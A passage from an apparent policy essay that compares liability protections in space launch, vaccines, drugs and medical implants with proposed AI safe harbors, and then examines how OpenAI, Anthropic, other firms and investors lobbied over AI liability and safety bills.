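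If claims exceed the insurance, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, and the company is liable for anything above that. Congress has to approve the money, and the company loses this protection if it caused the accident through willful misconduct. Companies involved in a launch must also waive most claims against one another, which protects suppliers much as channeling does.

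This arrangement suits entrants better than a flat insurance requirement would. A company testing a small rocket over the ocean may need far less insurance than one launching a large rocket near a city, and it gets the same government coverage above that amount.

Small companies did enter the launch market. SpaceX, founded in 2002, first reached orbit in 2008 with a small rocket. Rocket Lab reached orbit in 2018, and Virgin Orbit, Astra and Firefly followed. No accident in the first 30 years led to claims above the required insurance, so the government's promise cost taxpayers nothing in that period.

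The promise probably wasn't the main reason these companies entered the market, since several also had government contracts and wealthy backers. It also didn't keep them all in business, as Virgin Orbit went bankrupt in 2023 after a failed launch. SpaceX now carries out most American launches because its reusable rockets made it much cheaper than its rivals.

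## Pharmaceuticals: vaccines, implants and drug approval

Few companies that had left the vaccine business came back after Congress gave vaccine makers liability protection in 1986. Aircraft makers, by contrast, expanded after getting narrower protection, which covered only suits over old planes. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) reports that the United States had 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. By 2002, five companies made almost all routine childhood vaccines, and five of the eight recommended vaccines had a single supplier.

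### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Vaccines carry an unusual legal risk because millions of healthy children receive them, and a single flaw can injure many at once. This also makes the risk hard to insure.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most vaccine injury claims from manufacturers to a public fund. An injured person files a claim against the government in a special federal court and doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the person has to prove the cause. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The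 money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

Someone who rejects the fund's award can still sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds, such as an error in making a particular batch. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that the manufacturer should have used a safer design.

The program resembles channeling, except that a public fund takes the place of the operator. It suits small firms well because every maker of a covered vaccine gets the same protection and the tax rises with sales, unlike the flat charge that the owner of one small nuclear reactor may owe.

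Most of the makers that stopped producing vaccines did so before the lawsuits of the 1980s. Dow Chemical left in 1978, Pfizer and the Texas health department in 1979, and Parke-Davis in 1981. Danzon and Pereira suggest that a shortage of liability insurance in the mid-1970s may have contributed. But many of the discontinued products were versions of the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, which too many firms were already making. The evidence on pertussis vaccine, which lost three of its four makers, is also ambiguous. Danzon and Pereira attribute this loss to the 1980s litigation in one passage but list it among the withdrawals of 1970 to 1981 in another.

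Only three more manufacturers left the market between 1986 and 2003, apart from those that other companies bought. To test whether the Act was responsible, Danzon and Pereira examined all 241 vaccine licenses the government granted from 1901 to 2003, of which companies gave up 179. They estimated that the yearly chance of a company giving up a license was about 23% higher for vaccines in the compensation program, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a fall of a third to more than a doubling. So the study found no sign that the program kept manufacturers in the market, but it can't rule out a useful effect.

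The study also can't rule out lawsuits as a cause of the earlier departures. Companies were about 4 to 14 times as likely to give up a license after 1966 as before, depending on which other variables the model includes. Strict product liability spread from about that year, but the government also began buying vaccines in 1966, and drug regulation had become stricter in 1962. Danzon and Pereira could not separate the effects of these three changes.

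### Why few vaccine makers came back

Danzon and Pereira cite an estimate that 60% of vaccine production costs are fixed and another 25% depend on the number of batches. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year making ten million doses, enough for the whole country. The average cost is $10 a dose, but only $15 million, or $1.50 a dose, depends on how many doses the company finishes and sells. Once it has made its batches, the company is better off selling at any price above $1.50 than letting the vaccine expire. Two companies competing for the same customers can therefore push the price far below $10, until one leaves the market.

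The license data fit this account. Each additional company selling the same vaccine raised the chance of withdrawal by about 3%, while a sole supplier was about half as likely to withdraw as a company with competitors. Demand also mattered, as makers were about 60% less likely to withdraw a vaccine when the government recommended it for all children. But a childhood vaccine that protects for life can sell no more courses each year than there are children born.

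Protection from lawsuits did little to change these conditions. In 2004 Merck was the only American supplier of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. GSK had sold its own version in Britain since 1997, and the compensation program would have covered it throughout, but it did not win American approval until 2022. Pfizer did return to vaccines in 2009, when it bought Wyeth for $68 billion, partly for its vaccine business, but the purchase did not increase the number of suppliers.

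New science has attracted more firms to vaccines than the Act seems to have. *The New Global Economics of Vaccines*, from the British research group OHE, describes start-ups and returning multinationals that came to develop a new generation of vaccines.

The flu vaccine market shows that higher demand can bring in more suppliers. Four companies supplied the American market in 1999. One, Parkedale, quit after regulators found violations at its factory, writing off about $45 million rather than paying for improvements. Wyeth left in 2002. When British regulators closed Chiron's factory in 2004, American supply fell to 61 million doses instead of the planned 100 million. The US government then gave companies grants to expand and gradually widened its vaccination recommendation to cover 300 million people, up from about 200 million. The number of producers rose from three in 2004 to five in 2010.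 The compensation program began covering flu vaccine in 2005, so legal protection may have helped, but subsidies and a much larger market came in the same period.

The program's future became uncertain in 2025. In July, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to overhaul it, accusing it of failing to compensate people quickly and fairly. The same month, Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to end the manufacturers' protection. The secretary can add injuries to the official table by regulation, which would make more people eligible for payment but wouldn't by itself expose manufacturers to suits. In January 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that it would reduce the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. If the earlier pattern holds, losing a universal recommendation could drive out more suppliers than a moderate change to the compensation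 rules would.

### The 1962 drug law

In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over clinical trials. Companies got no liability cap or safe harbor in return, so the episode shows how compliance costs alone can affect small firms.

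In their 1977 article on prescription drugs, *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon compared the years before and after the law. They measured innovation by a new drug's sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Value of innovation | $1,220 million | $739 million | $727 million |
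| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

These figures imply that the four largest companies' innovation grew from about $293 million to $354 million, though inflation may account for some of the increase. Other companies' innovation fell 60%, from about $927 million to $373 million.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law if companies had already made the easiest discoveries. To test that explanation, Grabowski and Vernon compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was less extensive but scientists would have faced the same shortage of easy discoveries. The cost of developing a new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. They estimated that stricter regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. By the early 1970s,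 a new drug took eight to ten years and more than $10 million to develop, and fewer than one in ten drugs tested on people reached the market.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, similarly used Britain to study how regulation affected firms with large and small research budgets. Smaller American firms suffered what Thomas calls devastating losses of research productivity, while the largest had only moderate losses. The largest firms apparently ended up better off, because their sales gains from facing fewer competing drugs outweighed their research losses. Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs predicts this kind of result.

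Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide and many companies operated in both countries. But if British rules also raised costs, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of regulation.

Large companies had another advantage, because they could launch drugs abroad first. Of the 57 American-discovered drugs that reached the British market from 1960 to 1962, only 6 were sold there before they were sold in the United States. From 1972 to 1974, 18 of 28 were. A multinational could earn money from a drug in Britain while it waited for FDA approval. A small company without foreign operations had to find a partner and share the profit.

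Even so, the four largest companies' share of total drug sales hardly changed. The law seems to have concentrated the development of new drugs but not the whole market, at least by 1971. Many biotechnology start-ups now get around the cost of trials by selling or licensing the drugs they discover to large companies that can pay to finish the testing.

### Devices that get both approval and a shield

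Medical devices come closer to an AI safe harbor than drugs do, because the approval that costs a company money can also protect it from lawsuits. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives these average costs, which come from a survey of device companies:

| Class | What the maker must do | Average cost | Protection from suits |
|---|---|---|---|
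| III (high risk) | Run clinical trials | $75 million | Strong |
| II (moderate risk) | Show that the device is similar to one already on sale | $24 million | Partial |
| I (low risk) | Register the factory | Small fee | None |

The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower class. Rogers compared the types it moved with types it didn't move. After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of companies entering with their first device rose tenfold, and the number entering from other parts of the device industry rose fourfold. Prices of procedures that used these devices fell by 40%.

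The move from Class II to Class I is more informative because it removed both the approval process and whatever protection came with it. The number of new companies entering tripled, while the number of established device companies entering didn't change. New companies therefore did better without the protection and its conditions than with them. Rogers points out that small firms lose less than big ones when protection is removed, because they can go bankrupt.

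Newcomers may still value protection. The FDA picked the devices for this change in 1995, when the courts had not settled how far approval protected a device maker. The Supreme Court refused to block several claims over an approved device in 1996 and did not confirm strong protection for Class III until 2008. The companies may have avoided a $24 million expense without giving up much protection. Also, the FDA moves only familiar types of device, and a frontier AI model may be more like a new Class III device whose risks nobody knows yet.

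### Implant suppliers

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 suits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, as much as it would have received for the polymer in about 800 million implants.

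Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. These companies earned about 0.005% as much from implant materials as from polymers for other industries. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did so in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the rest wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove that it could pay.

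Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose demand for the material is 1 − p, so that nobody will buy it at a price of 1 or more, and each unit sold costs the supplier an expected amount l in legal losses. If the material costs nothing extra to produce, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. A moderate legal risk therefore raises the price. Once l reaches 1, no price that a customer would accept covers the risk, and the supplier leaves. It can do so cheaply if nearly all its sales are to other industries.

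To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves have discouraged research. From 1990 on, each category of implant had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected, a fall of 36%. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half.

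The damage extended well beyond start-ups. Patents fell by 18% to 38% across groups of companies of different sizes, though they fell less for the six largest patent holders than for the rest. Large implant makers could more easily insure their suppliers or buy materials abroad. DuPont's own polymer research didn't suffer, because its other customers still paid for it. The lawsuits against a rich supplier therefore mainly harmed the inventors who depended on it.

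Liability doesn't always reduce invention. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American firms in the 1980s in which those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They also cite their own earlier finding that device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because demand for safer devices fell. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits against device makers led the defendants and other companies selling the same kind of device to introduce fewer new products. The effect didn't spread to other kinds of device, and patenting didn't slow. The implant episode was worse because one group of suppliers served the whole industry.

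Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that supplies raw materials or parts for implants can ask a court to dismiss it from a suit early, as long as it had no role in designing, testing or making the implant and its material wasn't defective. Suppliers already had good defenses under ordinary law, as DuPont's victories show, but the act gave them a way to avoid paying for ten years of litigation. Suppliers had invoked the law in five cases by 2016 and won each time.

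Implant patents caught up with those for other devices four or five years after the law passed. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them better insurance. Still, this safe harbor seems to have spared companies the cost of proving in court that they had done nothing wrong, which the copyright safe harbor didn't do for Veoh.

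### From polymers to model weights

A large company that publishes its model weights resembles DuPont in some ways. It may earn little from any one use of the model, and the small firms that build on it may be unable to compensate the people they harm. If victims sue the large company instead, it can stop publishing and rely on its other business, leaving the small firms without models they can't make themselves. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

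The comparison fails in several places. Implant makers often had no other supplier, and finding and testing a new material was expensive. An AI start-up can usually switch to another open model, often a Chinese one, or pay for access to a closed one. Start-ups would also keep the models they had already downloaded, whereas an implant maker's supply of polymer runs out, so losing access to future models would hurt start-ups more slowly.

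DuPont also knew little about jaws. Suppliers of raw materials are protected because they can't be experts in everything their customers make. An AI developer decides what its model can do, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tests whether it does. It may not foresee a particular product, but it knows far more about the source of the danger than DuPont did. An AI law with the same terms as the 1998 Act might not protect such a developer, because the Act excludes suppliers that help to design or test the final product. Such a law would be a much better fit for a company that sells chips or rents out computing.

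Suppliers of implant materials only had to stay out of their customers' work to qualify for a safe harbor. A safe harbor with stricter conditions would be harder for an open-weight developer to use. Ball accepts that such developers can't guarantee several safeguards a certifier might ask for, and says the solution is unclear.

### Brand and generic drugs

In the market for ordinary drugs, the established company is more exposed to lawsuits than the generic drug makers that copy its brand-name drug once patents no longer stop them. Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can rely on the original safety and effectiveness trials if it shows that its version acts the same way in the body. It must also use the brand's warning label.

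In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $6.7 million to a musician who lost an arm after an injection of one of Wyeth's drugs. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court held that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court threw out similar claims against generic makers because federal law required them to copy the brand's label, so they couldn't also meet a state's demand for a better warning. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court applied the same reasoning to a drug's design and overturned a $21 million award against a generic maker.

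A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or a generic. Generic makers can still be sued over contaminated batches or for failing to update their labels to match the brand's, but since 2011 they have had much less to fear from lawsuits over inadequate warnings.

The liability shield costs generic drug makers almost nothing, because they qualify by following a rule that already binds them. Generics grew from about a fifth of American prescriptions in 1984 to more than three-quarters by 2010, before the Supreme Court protected their makers. Cheap approval and high demand for the drugs they copied better explain that growth. The shield probably helps companies with very low margins stay in the market, but it came too late to explain why they entered.

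Some states have gone further and made the brand company pay for injuries from its competitors' copies. California's highest court allowed such suits in 2017, reasoning that the brand company writes the warning everyone else must use. Massachusetts allowed them in 2018, but only if the brand company was reckless. Most courts have rejected such suits. A developer that had to pay for harm from every copy of its published model would be in a similar position. But the brand company has usually had years of monopoly profits before the copies arrive, while an open-weight developer's competitors can host its model on the day of release.

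The generic shield also depends on the maker's lack of control. A start-up that offers someone else's AI model unchanged could make much the same argument as a generic maker, but not if it retrains the model or removes its safeguards.

### What separates the four cases

| Case | Who got protection | Cost of qualifying | Could demand support several firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Makers of any covered vaccine, large or small | No separate fee, but full FDA approval | Often not |
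| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Nobody | No shield to qualify for; over $10 million per drug by the early 1970s | Yes |
| Implant materials, 1998 | Suppliers, which indirectly helped implant makers | Almost nothing | Yes, across many kinds of implant |
| Generic drugs, 2011 and 2013 | Firms that copy established drugs | Almost nothing beyond a cheap approval | Yes, for widely used drugs |

Vaccines and generic drugs are a useful comparison because manufacturers of both have strong protection from lawsuits. A company that wants to copy an existing vaccine can't use the short approval process for generic drugs, so it has to run new clinical trials, as Danzon and Pereira explain. It then has to compete for a limited number of children with a company that has already paid for its factory. Legal protection is worth little to a newcomer that can't expect to recover the cost of its trials and factory.

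Frontier AI has the vaccine industry's high fixed costs, but its customers are spending far more each year and want models for many different purposes. There is probably room for more than one or two suppliers, so protection from lawsuits could matter more to an AI entrant than it did to a vaccine maker. Expensive conditions could matter more too. The number of companies introducing new drugs fell from 51 to 23 in the years around the 1962 law, probably in part because approval became more expensive.

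## How established firms influence the terms

Congress passed the 1962 drug law after a scandal, and the largest drug companies seem to have gained from it without campaigning for it. The economist George Stigler thought this was unusual. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally seek regulation and that lawmakers design it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

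The argument concerns rules that give a few firms a large benefit each and spread the cost so widely that no one else loses much. The firms have good reason to hire lobbyists and give to campaigns, while a voter has little reason even to find out about the rule. Lawmakers need money and votes, so they tend to side with the firms, which are following the issue.

The $20 billion cap in the earlier example fits this description. It saves a large firm an expected $80 million a year. If three such firms had the cap, the public would bear another $240 million a year in expected losses, which is less than $2 per American household. Each firm could spend $10 million a year lobbying for the cap and still gain $70 million. Few people would write to a senator over $2, and the future victims, who would lose far more, don't yet know that they will be harmed.

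Stigler thought that industries especially want control over who may enter. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938. But he also noticed that politics can favor small firms, because they have more votes and sympathy than their sales would suggest. Small oil refiners got larger import quotas for their size than big ones did. The theory therefore predicts that organized firms will win, but not that the winners will be the largest firms.

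It also works best for rules that few voters notice, but many voters pay attention to AI. Two polls in May 2026 found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Future victims also have organized allies in plaintiffs' lawyers, because these lawyers earn a share of what their clients recover. But by May 2026, a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working at least partly on AI.

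### A say over the protection and its price

A company that lobbies for a simple cap can influence how much it saves. If it helps write a safe harbor, it can also influence what it and its competitors must do to qualify. It might ask for conditions so easy to meet that they hardly protect the public, or for conditions it already meets and its competitors don't.

If the large firm already does $4.5 million of the $5 million in qualifying work, it pays only $500,000 more for protection, while a start-up that does none of the work pays the full $5 million. Every item on the list may be good practice, so the large firm can honestly recommend the list and still gain an advantage.

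When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. SB 53 is not a safe harbor, but if a legislature offered a liability shield to companies that followed the same practices, the leaders would qualify with little extra effort. SB 3444 came close to offering a shield on those terms by accepting compliance with another state's similar law.

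Illinois's audits leave even more to the companies. Under SB 315, auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This is a reasonable way to hold companies to their promises, but if a later law made a clean audit a defense in court, a developer could qualify for that defense more easily by promising less.

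### Certifiers that compete for clients

Under Dean Ball's scheme, licensed private certifiers would write the conditions, and developers would choose which certifier to use. Ball wants several certifiers so that competition keeps the rules simple and cheap to comply with. Some could specialize in open-weight models, or in start-ups that build agents on other companies' models, which would help firms that a single standard might not suit.

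Developers may choose the least demanding certifier. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency.

Ball's main safeguard is that if the government revoked a certifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency. The government would also audit certifiers and renew their licenses periodically. To keep certifiers independent of the industry, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping recent employees of those companies off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

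The threat's effect depends on how often the government would carry it out. Suppose a lenient certifier saves the large firm $4 million a year compared with a strict one, and the firm would need six months to qualify elsewhere if its certifier lost its license. In the earlier example, full immunity is worth $100 million a year to this firm, so six months without it would cost $50 million. The strict certifier is the better choice only if the lenient one has more than an 8% chance each year of losing its license. A government that saves revocation for serious misconduct, as Ball intends, would probably use it less often than that. The threat would be much stronger if revocation also exposed the certifier's clients to suits over accidents that had already happened.

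The government might also hesitate to revoke an important certifier's license. If one body had certified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once. A start-up with the same certifier would also lose its protection because of a competitor's accident.

Low standards would worry victims, but they could help competition in one way, by letting start-ups into the scheme. The small firm in the example couldn't justify a $5 million certificate but might buy a cheap one.

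People from the leading companies have influenced this idea from the beginning. Ball took much of it from a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. Ball also expects certifiers to pass safety information between developers, because companies that share it directly might break antitrust law. Will Rinehart, the critic of New York's RAISE Act, has proposed an antitrust safe harbor so that OpenAI and Anthropic can work together on safety evaluations, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. This could spare both companies a lot of duplicate testing. But if the two leaders agree on which tests matter, later entrants may have to pass them.

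Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to create a voluntary pilot program for private bodies that assess AI systems. The program may soon provide some evidence about how certifiers behave.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April 2026. According to Munis, a spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

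In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Some people had taken the company's earlier silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement.

This explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's most valuable provision for developers, and a company that testifies for a bill normally wants its main provision. Still, OpenAI may have cared more about uniform rules, which would save it work in every state. OpenAI also gave up little by reversing its position, because the sponsor had already said in April that the shield would probably be removed.

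Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report dangerous incidents. That bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

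Transformer reports that SB 3261 later became SB 315 and that both companies endorsed it. The law as passed creates no new right to sue, so it does not include the liability for harm to children. OpenAI called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

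Neither company had much money at stake in Illinois alone. The state has about 4% of the American population, so if a catastrophe were equally likely to hurt people anywhere in the country, an Illinois shield would be worth roughly 4% of the $100 million a year in the earlier example, or $4 million. An audit might cost about the same. It mattered more whether other states or Congress would copy the law. Crowell & Moring thinks California, New York and Illinois have already created what amounts to a national standard.

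### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic had publicly argued that Congress should not override state AI laws without a strong federal law to replace them. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that a year later the company told Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

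On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals it had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Independent evaluators would assess developers, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control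 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. That bill would override much the same state laws but license the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. So the draft shares the weakness of Ball's scheme, but its evaluators would have no license to lose. It is less dangerous in one respect, because none of these reports describes a clean evaluation as a shield against damages.

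The draft would protect developers in another way, by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

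Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. If so, the draft is self-interested, but not obviously aimed at competitors. A start-up with a frontier model would get the same protection from a government order, and cheap evaluators would help it more than they would help Anthropic.

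According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated existing ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He also said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

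Anthropic's influence in Congress extends beyond its own draft. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Few start-ups could delay a bill that leading senators of both parties wanted.

### Other developers, investors and their money

Google and Meta have said less publicly about liability. Both companies and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand, and later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Union's code of practice, while Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty. Neither Munis nor Transformer reports Google's or Meta's position on the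 Illinois bills. Several trade groups opposed SB 315, and a company can oppose a bill through a trade group without being named.

Smaller developers don't all want the same thing. Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, and signed the code of practice the same month. In the United States, Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organized a letter against SB 1047 that more than 100 start-ups signed.

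The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a champion of "little tech". It backs the American Innovators Network, a lobby group that opposed SB 315, although the law exempts small developers from its expensive duties. The group could reasonably worry that lawmakers will lower the threshold later, or that start-ups will grow past it. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, an incumbent; Mistral, an open-weight developer; and Cursor, a coding company that builds on other companies' models, so its interests differ from those of a typical start-up.

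By May, the firm had given $115.5 million to political groups for the 2026 midterm elections, more than any other donor, according to a New York Times analysis that Transformer cites. Some of this probably went to cryptocurrency causes, which the firm also funds. It is a main backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another donor, though OpenAI distanced itself from the group in May. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group's advocacy arm supported SB 315 only after the bill had passed, Transformer reports.

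A frontier developer also funds the other side. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Amodei later gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Public First Action gave $500,000 to a super PAC opposing a congressional rival of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Meta has its own super PACs for state elections.

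Consumer groups have much less to spend than established firms, but they have won some of these disputes. In 2025 they were among more than 100 organizations that wrote to Congress opposing a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Much of the technology industry had wanted the moratorium, so the vote is a good counterexample to Stigler's theory that regulation generally serves the industry it regulates.

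### Telling capture from sincere support

A company can gain from a rule that it thinks is right. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from them. Safety groups and frontier developers could similarly support SB 315 for different reasons.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for a company's position if the company supports rules that burden it more than its small rivals, or opposes protection that it would receive. It is a stronger explanation if the company supports protection that excludes entrants.

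| Company | Backed rules that cost it more than small rivals? | Backed protection that excluded entrants? | Opposed protection it would have received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, SB 315; but opposed SB 1047 | Yes, SB 3444 | Yes, but only after testifying for SB 3444 |
| Anthropic | Yes, SB 53 and SB 315; but its draft would override both | No known case | Yes, SB 3444; but its draft would make models harder to block |
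| Google | Yes, the EU code; but opposed SB 1047 | No known case | No known case |
| Meta | No; refused the EU code and opposed SB 1047 | No known case | No known case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not a developer; its lobby group opposed SB 315 | No known case | No known case |

OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which set a high threshold and easy conditions, is the clearest example of a company backing terms that would have favored large developers. The threshold may still have come from a sincere belief that only very expensive models could cause a catastrophe.

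Anthropic's opposition to the same bill is the best evidence in the table against capture, because the company would have qualified for the shield. But experts were already telling Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it. The position also suited a company that markets itself on safety and was competing with the bill's main supporter.

Both companies' support for SB 315 fits either reading. They will pay for audits that small developers won't, but the cost is probably tiny next to their revenue. Transformer takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous. The law could even help them compete against another large company that had invested less in safety.

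Meta's record looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation than an attempt to burden smaller firms. The rules it opposed would have caused problems for a company that publishes its model weights, and many small open-weight developers had the same complaint. Google's record is too mixed to reveal much about its motives.

Companies' private requests are better evidence of what they want than their public endorsements, because they don't expect the requests to win them goodwill. Anthropic opposed a liability shield in one state, but in a confidential draft it asked Congress to limit what the government can do to its models. That draft has drawn scrutiny that other companies' lobbying has not, because it is the only confidential proposal discussed here that became public. Nobody knows whether a leaked draft from OpenAI, Google or Meta would look better or worse.

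## Terms that would help or hurt new entrants

Companies lobby over the details of a liability law because changing one clause can determine whether the law helps entrants or incumbents. The calculations in this section reuse two earlier examples. The small firm is worth $1 billion, with revenue of $100 million, and each large firm is worth $500 billion, with revenue of $50 billion. Each firm has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion accident.

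### One cap or a scaled cap

A $20 billion cap doesn't help a small firm that can lose at most $1 billion, while a $500 million cap halves its possible loss. The lower cap costs victims far less if the small firm has the accident, when they collect $500 million instead of the $1 billion they would get without a cap, than if a large firm has it, when they collect $500 million instead of $100 billion.

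Lawmakers could avoid most of that loss by scaling the cap to a firm's size. If a firm owed at most five times its yearly revenue, the small firm's cap would be $500 million and a large firm's $250 billion, so the large firm would still pay for the whole accident. This version favors entrants most, but it gives large companies a reason to move risky models into small subsidiaries unless the law counts affiliates' revenue. It would also give a developer with no sales a cap of zero, however much its investors had given it.

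A cap scaled to hazard, like the insurance requirement for rocket launches, would favor firms with less dangerous models, but a start-up with a dangerous model would face much the same cap as Google. Someone would have to estimate the hazard, which is far harder for a model than for a rocket.

Trout's proposal based on nuclear power would set the cap well above what developers can pay and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. A cap above what developers can pay doesn't reduce what an uninsured entrant could lose, and only limits how much insurance the entrant has to buy.

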